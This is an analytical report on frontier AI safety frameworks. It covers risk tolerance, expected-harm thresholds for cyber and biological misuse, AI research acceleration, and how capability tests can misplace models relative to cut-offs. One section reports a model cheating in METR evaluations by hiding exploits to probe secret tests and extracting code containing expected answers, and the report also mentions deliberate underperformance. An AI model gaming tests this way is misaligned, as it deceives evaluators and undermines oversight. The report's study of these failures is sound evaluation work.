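*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. On the criteria for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a developer is willing to accept, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

Most frameworks describe outcomes to avoid. Meta scored 75% on this narrower point because it names catastrophic outcomes for each kind of risk, and xAI gives figures for misuse (more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage). OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But none of the twelve combines severity with a probability. OpenAI could therefore accept either a one-in-ten or a one-in-ten-thousand yearly chance of a $200 billion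 loss without contradicting its definition, although the expected loss is $20 billion a year in the first case and $20 million in the second.

None of the frameworks documents how the developer chose its tolerance. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for giving their indicators numerical cut-offs. A typical threshold is "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives someone compared with other tools. The framework does not specify how much uplift is meaningful.

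A developer that states no tolerance for risk still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. The study argues that outsiders can hardly examine an implicit tolerance, and that stating it also makes any later weakening visible.

The scores cover published text, so a developer with careful internal estimates could still score badly. They also involve judgment. Anthropic's score applies to a policy it replaced in February 2026. The study does not check whether the thresholds are in the right place.

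### Calculating expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a way to fill in the missing steps for misuse, where a person uses an AI system to cause harm. The yearly harm from one kind of attack is

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the average damage per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference from a world without it:

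$$\Delta E[H] = N_{\mathrm{AI}}\,P_{\mathrm{AI}}\,h_{\mathrm{AI}} - N_0\,P_0\,h_0.$$

A full estimate repeats this for each kind of attack and adds the results. The last step is to multiply the added harm by an exposure factor *s*, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access and lower when only vetted customers have access. It can exceed 1 when the developer releases the model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

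In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI and succeed in 2% of them. Each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $20 million. If a new model is released publicly, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed in 3%, which raises the total to $45 million and means the model adds $25 million of harm. The developer plans to give access only to vetted customers, which it expects will reduce the added harm to 40% of that, or $10 million. This is below its stated tolerance of $15 million, so the trigger does not fire. If the success rate with the model is 4% instead of 3%, the total is $60 million and the added harm from public release is $40 million. Restricting access then reduces the added harm to $16 million, which is above the tolerance, so the trigger fires.

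A change of one percentage point in a quantity that nobody can measure exactly has reversed the decision. An auditor should therefore vary each assumption and report which ones flip the decision and how far they have to move:

| Assumption | Value used | Value at which the decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year with AI | 1,500 | 1,917 |
| Success rate with AI | 3% | 3.83% |
| Damage per success, with or without AI | $1 million | $1.5 million |
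| Success rate without AI | 2% | 0.75% |
| Exposure factor for vetted access | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Tolerated added harm | $15 million | $10 million |

The decision is most sensitive to the number of attempts and the success rate with AI, since a 28% error in either would flip it. The success rate without AI would have to be wrong by more than half. How worrying this is depends on how well each value is known. An exposure factor based on a guess about vetting deserves more suspicion than a damage figure based on thousands of insurance claims, even though a 50% error in either would flip the decision.

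Changing one assumption at a time can also miss a problem. With 1,700 attempts the scaled harm is $12.4 million, and with a success rate of 3.5% it is $13 million. Both are under the tolerance, but making both changes together gives $15.8 million, which is over it.

The developer still has to derive the cut-off from this calculation. Suppose that a score of 60 on a hacking test corresponds to a 3% success rate, and that every ten points add one percentage point. For vetted customers, the decision changes at a success rate of 3.83%, or a score of about 68. For public release, it changes at 2.33%, or about 53, so a model that scores 60 would be under the cut-off for vetted customers but over it for the public. A cautious developer would set both cut-offs lower to leave a safety margin. An auditor who sees only the number 68 in a policy cannot tell whether the developer calculated it this way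 or added a few points to its latest model's score.

### A cyber estimate built on judgment

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies the method to cyberattacks, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 as its test case. It starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper divides this total among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure, and estimates how many extra attempts of each kind there would be and how often they would succeed. It estimates that the model would add $67.9 billion of harm a year if the public had access to it.

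Most of the inputs are the authors' own judgments. They picked the starting values for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion. They took their benchmark for acceptable harm, $1 billion, from the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. That definition covers damage from a single incident, while the paper's total is a yearly sum, mostly of small frauds.

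The paper tests its result against the uncertainty in the starting estimate. The added harm, in billions of dollars a year, comes out as follows:

| Release condition | Baseline $100bn | Baseline $500bn | Baseline $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
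| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The figure for public access exceeds $1 billion in every column, and the figure for vetted access stays below it. Only the claims about public access are strong, because the figures for vetted customers depend on unsupported guesses about how many criminals the vetting keeps out. The safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the central estimate under $1 billion. An auditor could check whether they meet that target using data on how often false identities get through and how often users defeat the model's refusals.

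Another important assumption is missing from that table. The calculation counts only the extra attempts that AI brings and assumes that existing criminals succeed no more often than before. For phishing, the paper assumes 80 million attempts without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success. AI adds 16 million attempts with a 12% success rate, causing $19.2 billion of damage. If the original 80 million attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, the damage would rise by another $16 billion.

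Making the same change for all six kinds of attack where the paper's estimates include higher success rates from AI brings the public-access total to about $164 billion. The figure for vetted customers rises from $0.32 billion to about $0.82 billion, or to about $1.65 billion with the $1 trillion baseline. The conclusion about vetted access then depends on whether established criminals also use the model, rather than only newcomers, which seems likely. In the invented example, the same shortcut would count only the 500 extra attempts, so the scaled harm would be $8 million even with a 4% success rate, and the trigger would not fire.

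The paper also makes no allowance for defenders who use AI. By its calculation, if defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from phishing and other mass crime, the public-access total would fall to $30.7 billion, which would not change the verdict.

A more fundamental problem with using this estimate to place a cut-off is that nearly three quarters of the total comes from mass crime, which barely depends on how good the model is at advanced hacking. By the paper's figures, a model that completed no attacks in the main hacking test would still add $49.9 billion, so with a tolerance of $1 billion a year, no score on that test is low enough to permit public release.

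The proposed cut-off is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not on the dollar figures, and would stand even if those figures changed, according to the paper. A model reaches the cut-off when it completes all 32 steps at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. In practice, one complete run is enough, because the statistical bound used to define "distinguishable" rises above zero after a single success. Fixing the budget matters because models get further when they can work longer.

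Earlier models in the paper's comparison never finished the chain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have set off the trigger. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross. The proposed cut-off is easy to check and harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. But it marks where a new ability appears, and nobody has shown that the harm becomes intolerable at the same point.

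### Why biology has no number

The paper applies the same method to biological weapons but does not give a cut-off. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and damage, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that *N* is effectively zero, nobody has observed *P* for a complete attack, and *h* is a hypothetical number of casualties. An analyst could assign values to all three but could not test the result against past attacks.

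The structure of the risk is easier to describe. An attacker has to get through six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, so the overall probability of success is a product:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_6,$$

where each *p* is the chance of passing that stage after passing the ones before it. AI has so far helped most with stages that depend on information. Physical work and hands-on skill remain the main barriers, though the paper cites laboratory automation and biological design tools as evidence that these are weakening. If attackers already pass a stage half the time, perfect help with it can at most double *P*. A stage that they pass 1% of the time leaves room for a hundredfold increase. This is a good reason to watch the hard stages most closely, but few of the existing tests cover them.

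The paper therefore specifies what a cut-off would look like once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and analysts would run those estimates through many simulations. The trigger would fire if AI multiplied *P* by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulations, with the gain concentrated in the hard stages. The factor of two comes from Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan such work. Claude Opus 4 raised the score on written protocols 1.82 times and Claude Opus 4.5 raised it 1.97 times, just short of the preset line, while Anthropic judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the published figures had no error ranges, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may not be meaningful. A doubled protocol score also does not mean that the chance of an attack has doubled.

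Thresholds defined in words have not solved the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading of its higher biological threshold, "many models already" give significant help to people working on novel weapons. It considered that reading far from the danger it had in mind and expected to revise the wording. Until it does, an auditor has to decide whether to apply the threshold as written or as Anthropic intended it.

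### Measuring the rate of progress

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of building better ones. It has no single route to harm, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* drops expected harm here and measures how quickly a company's models improve. If *C* is a model's capability score and *t* its release date, the rate of improvement between two of the company's models is

$$r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}}.$$

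The trigger fires when *r* is at least five times the company's earlier rate over a period of at least three months. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

For Mythos Preview, the authors used Anthropic's own version of the index, which has a different selection of benchmarks. The model scored 161, against 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, and the trigger does not fire.

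The multiple of five comes from OpenAI's framework, which refers to a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic uses a doubling of the rate of progress, and Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". The paper reconciles the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds by comparing the extra progress they imply. Three months at five times the normal rate bring a year's extra progress, as does a full year at twice the normal rate.

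The two cut-offs match only for those durations. A company that improved at three times its old rate for two years would gain four extra years of progress without reaching a ratio of five. A test of speed alone will miss a long, moderate acceleration, which seems more likely than a short, sharp one. Adding a second condition for total extra progress would fix this.

In other respects the test is well designed. It needs only scores and dates, and it compares progress with a fixed period because a moving baseline would hide a gradual acceleration. It can fire whether or not AI caused the speed-up. The stated reason is that faster progress increases other risks whatever its cause. But the test always fires late, because the gain it measures took place before the new model was available to help with research. The threshold of five is also not based on a level of harm judged tolerable. Companies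 had already accepted that number, and nobody has shown that four is safe.

### Anthropic's twofold yardstick

Anthropic's policy of April 2026, as the same paper quotes it, sets two conditions for this threshold. The company must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, and it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling. Anthropic explains that doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, through more hardware and better methods, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Making every researcher twice as productive might fall well short of doubling the rate of progress.

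Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 22, 2026) reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Anthropic had also found in July that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that the autonomy tests no longer distinguished between models and that the July finding was based on "vibes".

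Anthropic added in September that external testing had produced consistent findings, but this is weaker support than it sounds. METR (2026), whose summary appears in the card, tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. It examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but noted that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

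On November 5 METR published a much deeper investigation, based on internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its central result, that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

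Whether she is right depends partly on the comparison. The figure of 1.9 compares current progress with past progress, but Anthropic's policy compares it with what the company would now achieve without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the other 20% would have happened anyway, and the baseline has to rise accordingly:

| Measured rate (past rate = 1) | Estimated rate now without AI | Ratio under the policy's wording |
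|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.8 | 1.36 | 2.1 |

On this reading, the central estimate is some way below two, and only the top of the interval exceeds it. However, the policy also applies if Anthropic *expects* a doubling. METR found, with little confidence, no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, and it believed AI's contribution was growing. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend as a forecast than as a measurement. The September card reported only what the company's measures showed, and it added the word "sustained", which is not in the April wording. A trigger auditor would ask Anthropic how many months count as sustained and whether it had made a forecast.

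An outsider checking the claim would need the scores and completion dates of all the models, including those the company has not released. thezvi reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic had finished training one of them in July, two months before the September card. The outsider would also need to know which benchmarks the index uses and how the result changes when others replace them. METR cautioned that the index covers easily verified tasks, which could exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow.

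Establishing the cause of the acceleration is harder and requires records of computing power, staffing and research methods. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, points out that methods, data and the organisation of research may have changed at the same time. Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

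METR had much of this material, but Anthropic withheld from METR's readers most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the decision by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. He also promised a company report on how Anthropic measures up to its policy.

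### The objection from false precision

People chose most of the numbers behind a figure such as $67.9 billion, although it looks like a measurement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a corporate network succeeds, 60% from the simulated attack and 8.4% from multiplying the probabilities of the separate stages, and does not resolve the difference. A developer could adjust the inputs until the answer fell below its tolerance and then present the result as science. On this view, a plain description of the danger is more honest and leaves experts free to use their judgment.

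A plain description still rests on assumptions. A developer that releases a model because it sees no risk of "severe harm" has assumed something about how many people will misuse it, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. A reviewer who disagrees has nothing specific to challenge. The cyber estimate's inputs are public, so anyone with the tables can see that it assumes existing criminals gain nothing from AI, correct that assumption and check whether the verdict on vetted access changes.

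The second argument is stronger for cyber risk, provided that developers publish ranges and the values at which the decision changes. The false precision comes from treating a single central figure as the answer. If the harm from public release exceeds the tolerance across the whole plausible range, the exact figure matters little. If the decision on vetted access changes within that range, the developer learns that it needs to measure how well its vetting works before relying on it.

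The objection is right about biology, at least for now, because a dollar or casualty figure there would be almost entirely guesswork, with no record to correct it. A developer can still write down the stages, the evidence missing for each, and what it will do in the meantime, such as adding safeguards whenever its tests cannot rule out serious help to an attacker. An auditor can examine that plan even without a figure.

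## Whether the test can place a system on the right side of the cut-off

A trigger depends on a test, and the test can put a system on the wrong side of the cut-off even when the indicator and cut-off are right and the people involved are honest. Testers try a limited number of tasks, decide how to count doubtful results, and bring out only as much of a model's ability as their tools and time allow.

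### Chance and the number of tasks

Suppose a trigger fires when a model succeeds on at least 20% of a certain kind of hacking task. The model's true success rate is 25%, so the trigger should fire. If the testers use 20 independent tasks, firing takes four successes, and the chance of getting three or fewer is

$$P(X \le 3)=\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{20}{k}\,0.25^{k}\,0.75^{20-k}\approx 0.23.$$

The model therefore has about a 23% chance of scoring below the cut-off through luck alone. The chance falls to about 10% with 100 tasks and below 1% with roughly 400.

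A stricter rule asks for more than a low score. The testers calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest true success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, and the trigger fires unless that bound lies below the cut-off. In the exact two-sided 95% version, the bound is the rate at which a result this low or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time. After no successes in *n* trials it is

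$$p_U = 1-0.025^{1/n},$$

so 0 successes in 25 trials leave a true rate of up to 13.7%, and 0 in 60 leave up to 6.0%.

*R-BED* works through both cases for an invented customer-service agent that must not pay refunds above a limit. Its testers decide in advance to tolerate a failure rate of at most 10%. They try 25 times to force through a refund above the limit and never succeed, but the claim that the limit holds is still "unresolved", which does not count as safe under the method's rules. After engineers add a separate control, 60 unsuccessful attempts are enough to support the claim.

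The two rules behave very differently in the hacking example. With 20 tasks, a single success sets off the bound rule, because one success in 20 leaves a true rate of up to 25%. With 100 tasks it takes twelve. The chance that the trigger fires is then as follows:

| True success rate | Score rule, 20 tasks | Score rule, 100 tasks | Bound rule, 20 tasks | Bound rule, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
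| 5% | 2% | under 1% | 64% | under 1% |
| 15% | 35% | 11% | 96% | 84% |
| 25% | 77% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

Under the score rule, the burden of proof is on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. They have to produce the four successes, so a test too small to produce them reliably favors the developer. The bound rule instead requires the developer to show that the model is below the line, which gives developers a reason to want a bigger test. A developer whose model succeeds 5% of the time can cut its risk of a false firing from 64% to under 1% by paying for 80 more tasks, which would gain it almost nothing under the score rule. The drawback is that a model at 15%, which is harmless by the trigger's own definition, will usually set off the bound rule even with 100 tasks.

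A third rule, which fires only if the score is significantly above the cut-off, is the worst of the three at detecting danger, though it sounds the most rigorous. With 20 tasks, it would need nine successes to fire, and a model with a true success rate of 25% would reach that number about 4% of the time.

The policy also has to specify whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. *R-BED* gives 29 as the number of clean trials needed to show that a rate is below 10%. It uses a one-sided bound, which allows a 5% chance that the true rate is above the bound, instead of the 2.5% that a two-sided bound allows. After 30 clean trials, the one-sided bound is 9.5% and the two-sided bound is 11.6%, so a trigger set at 10% would fire under one and not the other.

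The choice of rule would also matter for Anthropic's twofold yardstick for research progress. METR's central estimate was just below two, and its interval extended well above. Even setting aside the problem of separating out AI's share, METR's result would meet the yardstick under a rule that used the upper bound but not under one that used the central estimate.

These calculations assume independent trials, and trials are often not independent. METR, for example, runs each of its software tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that a model always solves adds very little information. If *n* tasks are run *m* times each and runs of the same task have correlation *ρ*, the effective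 number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If the model solves the mixed tasks half the time, *ρ* is about two thirds, and 120 runs spread across 20 tasks carry about as much information as 28 independent trials. A developer that treats all 120 runs as independent would report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

### When the scoring rule decides

METR's time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the curve is

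$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t,$$

where *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, *α* reflects the model's ability and *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to one half gives a horizon of 2<sup>*α*/*β*</sup> minutes. Because the ratio is an exponent, raising it by one doubles the horizon, so a change in how testers score a few long tasks can move the answer by many hours.

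In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. Applying a hypothetical trigger at 40 hours to the results gives:

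| How cheating counts | Horizon | 95% interval | Fires on the estimate? | Fires unless upper bound is below 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | Borderline |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – | Yes | Yes |

Every row uses the same model and the same recorded runs. If a trigger is set at a 40-hour horizon without a rule for scoring cheating, whoever scores the runs decides whether it fires. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

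None of the three is the obvious choice for every trigger. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense if the trigger concerns useful research, because copying the expected answer is not research. But the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, so the resulting figure can be too low. For a trigger about hacking, scoring a cheat as a failure would be a mistake, because finding a hole in the test environment looks a lot like the ability being tested. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks in Sol's case, though it seems the neutral option. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run those tasks again. If there is no time, the testers should report all three figures, and a trigger meant to be cautious should use the highest one that is relevant to the danger it covers.

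METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a reasonable response to an uninformative measurement, but it is expert judgment, and a policy that relies on it should name the experts and the evidence they may use.

The scoring method affects results even when nobody cheats. According to METR, agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic checks score it. A trigger based on the ability to produce usable software might therefore be met under automatic scoring but not under human review.

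The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that human measurements were missing or unreliable for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, so METR used an expert's value. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

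Applying that factor to Sol's 11.3 hours gives a range of about 5 to 26 hours, which is still under the 40-hour cut-off. Changing how cheating is scored moves the same estimate more than sixfold, so for this model and this cut-off, settling the scoring rule matters more than improving the human times. With a cut-off of 15 hours, both would matter. METR (2026) wrote in a January note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and the same caution applies to a model 10% below a cut-off.

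### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when a model solves so many of its tasks that the result no longer shows how much more the model could do. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026. Since then, the chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks on which it often fails. If a model solved every task, a larger *α* would always fit the results better, so the results would set no upper limit on the horizon. A few failures do set a limit, but it can be implausibly high. The upper end of Sol's second interval is 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

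Whether saturation harms a trigger depends on its cut-off. If the cut-off is four hours, a model that solves most of the ten-hour tasks is clearly over it, and the trigger can fire. If the cut-off is 40 hours, a reading of 30 is not evidence that the model is under it. The test supports at most "probably more than 16 hours", so it can't show which side of the cut-off the model is on. A 40-hour trigger that relies on this set of tasks is therefore mis-specified from the start. An auditor can establish this without running a model, by counting the tasks at or above the cut-off that have trustworthy human times.

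Adding harder tasks helps for a while. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased those of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. Lee (2026) then wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete, and the warning came about fourteen weeks after the expansion. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

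Whoever writes a trigger can plan for a saturated test. For instance, if a model solves more than 80% of the hardest tasks, the trigger could treat the cut-off as reached until someone supplies a harder test. The trigger may then fire on a harmless model because the test is old, but the developer will at least have a reason to pay for new tasks, which it lacks if a saturated test lets its models through.

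Tests can also be uninformative in the middle of their range. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. A tenfold jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. A cut-off at ten minutes would separate systems that barely differ in ability. Today's leading models are far past that range, but there could be a similar range among longer tasks, which are too few to reveal it.

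A test can also be too hard. A model that fails all ten attempts at the simulated 32-step attack in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. A count of completed attacks would not show whether the model had stopped at step 3 or step 31.

### Honest under-elicitation

Testers can also fail to bring out an ability the model has. They may give it a clumsy tool, cut it off before it finishes, or count its refusals to do dangerous tasks as inability. This under-elicitation can happen without bad intent, unlike a model's deliberate underperformance.

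Collecting more data does not correct for poor testing. Suppose a model could solve 25% of the tasks with good tools but solves 15% with the tools it gets. A test with 1,000 independent tasks would give an interval from about 13% to 17%, entirely below a cut-off of 20%. The model would be cleared under both the score rule and the bound rule, and the narrow interval would make the mistake look reliable. Testing errors also tend to understate ability, because even skilful testing can't bring out an ability that does not exist, apart from cases where the model cheats or already knows the answers. Ordinary carelessness will therefore mostly cause missed firings.

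The process METR describes for measuring time horizons shows what a serious effort involves. Testers first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step) and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it on a separate, larger set, about a thousand runs in all, and check whether it had enough tokens to finish. The sets are separate because adjusting the scaffold on the final tasks could produce a score that holds only for those tasks. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

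For Sol, OpenAI gave METR a guide to its own agent software and a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual refusals. An outside tester without that help might have measured the model's refusals instead of its abilities. Even with that help, two weeks is short compared with the months users will spend finding better ways to run a released model.

### Safety margins and precautionary firing

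A developer can allow for these errors by acting at a working line below the real cut-off. The size of the gap should come from the errors that it is meant to cover. Suppose that danger begins at a horizon of 40 hours, that better tools could raise the measured horizon by half, and that the next test is four months away, by which time further training may have doubled the horizon. The working line is then

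$$\frac{40}{1.5\times 2}\approx 13\text{ hours}.$$

This margin covers elicitation and time but not random error, so the developer should still compare an upper confidence bound with the 13-hour line. Sol's standard estimate of 11.3 hours is under that line, but its upper bound is 40 hours, so a developer following this policy would act.

If horizons keep doubling every four months, a developer's models will reach 13 hours a little over six months before they reach 40, so the margin adds that much time under extra safeguards. This may be a small burden if the safeguards consist of monitoring, but it is a large one if they stop a release. A developer can reduce the margin by testing more often or improving elicitation, and it should be able to show that it has done so before it moves the line.

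Sometimes the uncertainty is too large for any sensible margin, and the developer has to decide whether to fire the trigger because it cannot rule the danger out, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber level. If *q* is the probability that the model is really over the line, *H* the expected harm that safeguards would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, firing is worthwhile when

$$qH > C.$$

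If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $2 billion in harm from a system past the cut-off, they are justified when the probability that the system is past it is at least 2.5%. A 95% confidence bound does not give this probability, so the developer has to estimate it from the test and everything else it knows, including results for similar models.

Safeguards applied as a precaution may shut out legitimate users such as security researchers. Firing the trigger as a precaution can also turn it into a permanent requirement. If doubt is enough to fire it and the tests are saturated, every new model will fire it, and a model well past the danger point will get the same response as one that is merely hard to test. That may be the right policy, but the developer should adopt it openly and state in advance which result would lift the safeguards. Otherwise, safeguards triggered by doubt have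 no end point.

A wide interval does not always call for precaution. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at between 75 and 350 minutes, a nearly fivefold range. Even the top of that range, just under six hours, would be far below a 40-hour cut-off.

### What an auditor should request

The auditor should first ask for the scoring rule, in a version dated before the results came in. It should specify how to score cheating, refusals, broken tasks and runs that reached the time or token limit. It should also specify whether the trigger uses the score or a confidence bound, and which bound. If the developer changed the rule afterwards, perhaps for a good reason, the auditor should apply both versions and check whether the system meets the trigger under one but not the other.

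Checking whether the test can place a system on the right side of the cut-off requires item-level results, meaning the outcome of every run of each task and the reason for any changed score. METR uses software and manual checks to flag possible cheating, and several human reviewers then judge the flagged runs. Cheating that goes unflagged counts as success, so the auditor should also read a sample of unflagged runs. Detailed data let outsiders find problems that a single published score would hide. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's public data. ErnestScribbler completed much of a similar reanalysis but had to ask METR for more data to test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the measured rate of progress.

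A report that gives an interval should explain how it was calculated, particularly the number of trials and whether the calculation treats repeated runs or related tasks as independent. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and tasks in the same family tend to have similar results. An auditor can recalculate the interval by family and check whether its upper end now crosses the cut-off.

Elicitation records should list the scaffolds and prompts that the testers tried, the score each produced on the development tasks, and the share of runs that used up their token budget. The most useful check is to double the budget on a sample of tasks. If the success rate rises from 12% to 18%, the original 12% was only a lower bound on what the model can do. The auditor should also ask what the developer knows that the testers didn't. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist"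 of questions that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities were not misleading. But they were OpenAI's own statements, so an auditor should ask for the records behind any answer that could change whether the trigger fires.

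## When an earlier approval stops being valid

After testers finish their work, the developer goes on changing the system, customers find new uses for it, and researchers learn things that the testers did not know. Four kinds of event can set off an expiry trigger:

| Event | Example | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A date passes | An approval given for 90 days reaches day 91. | Anyone with a calendar |
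| The system changes | A developer replaces the model inside a customer-service agent. | The developer, or only the model's supplier |
| The use changes | A hospital gives patients a tool that testers tried only with doctors. | The organisation using the system |
| New evidence appears | Researchers find the test's answers in the model's training data. | Often an outsider |

An approval can expire on a set date without anyone making a judgment, but when a change or a new finding might invalidate it, someone has to notice and decide whether it matters. Aviation engineers have worked on this problem for longer than anyone in AI.

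### The aviation standard for software tools

Engineers who write flight software use other programs to generate and test it. A faulty testing program could pass faulty flight software, so engineers first have to qualify the testing program under DO-330, which means showing that they can rely on its output. *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (2013) describes the process as "domain independent", so engineers can also use it outside aviation.

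A qualification covers a particular tool in a particular setting. Drawing on AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215*, a booklet about the standard, Zietsman sets out what happens when a company wants to use a qualified tool again:

| Situation | Does the company have to qualify the tool again? |
|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | No, as long as the qualification level, records, operating environment, tool requirements and version are all the same |
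| Only the environment has changed | No, if the company shows that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool has changed | Yes, but only for the parts that an impact analysis finds affected |

A change to a tool, whatever its size, matters if it affects how the tool's output relates to the safety objectives that output supports. Suppose a tool checks that engineers have tested every line of the flight software. A new version could redesign every screen without changing the checking routine, and most of the old qualification would still hold. But a one-character edit that makes the tool count skipped lines as tested would undermine all of it.

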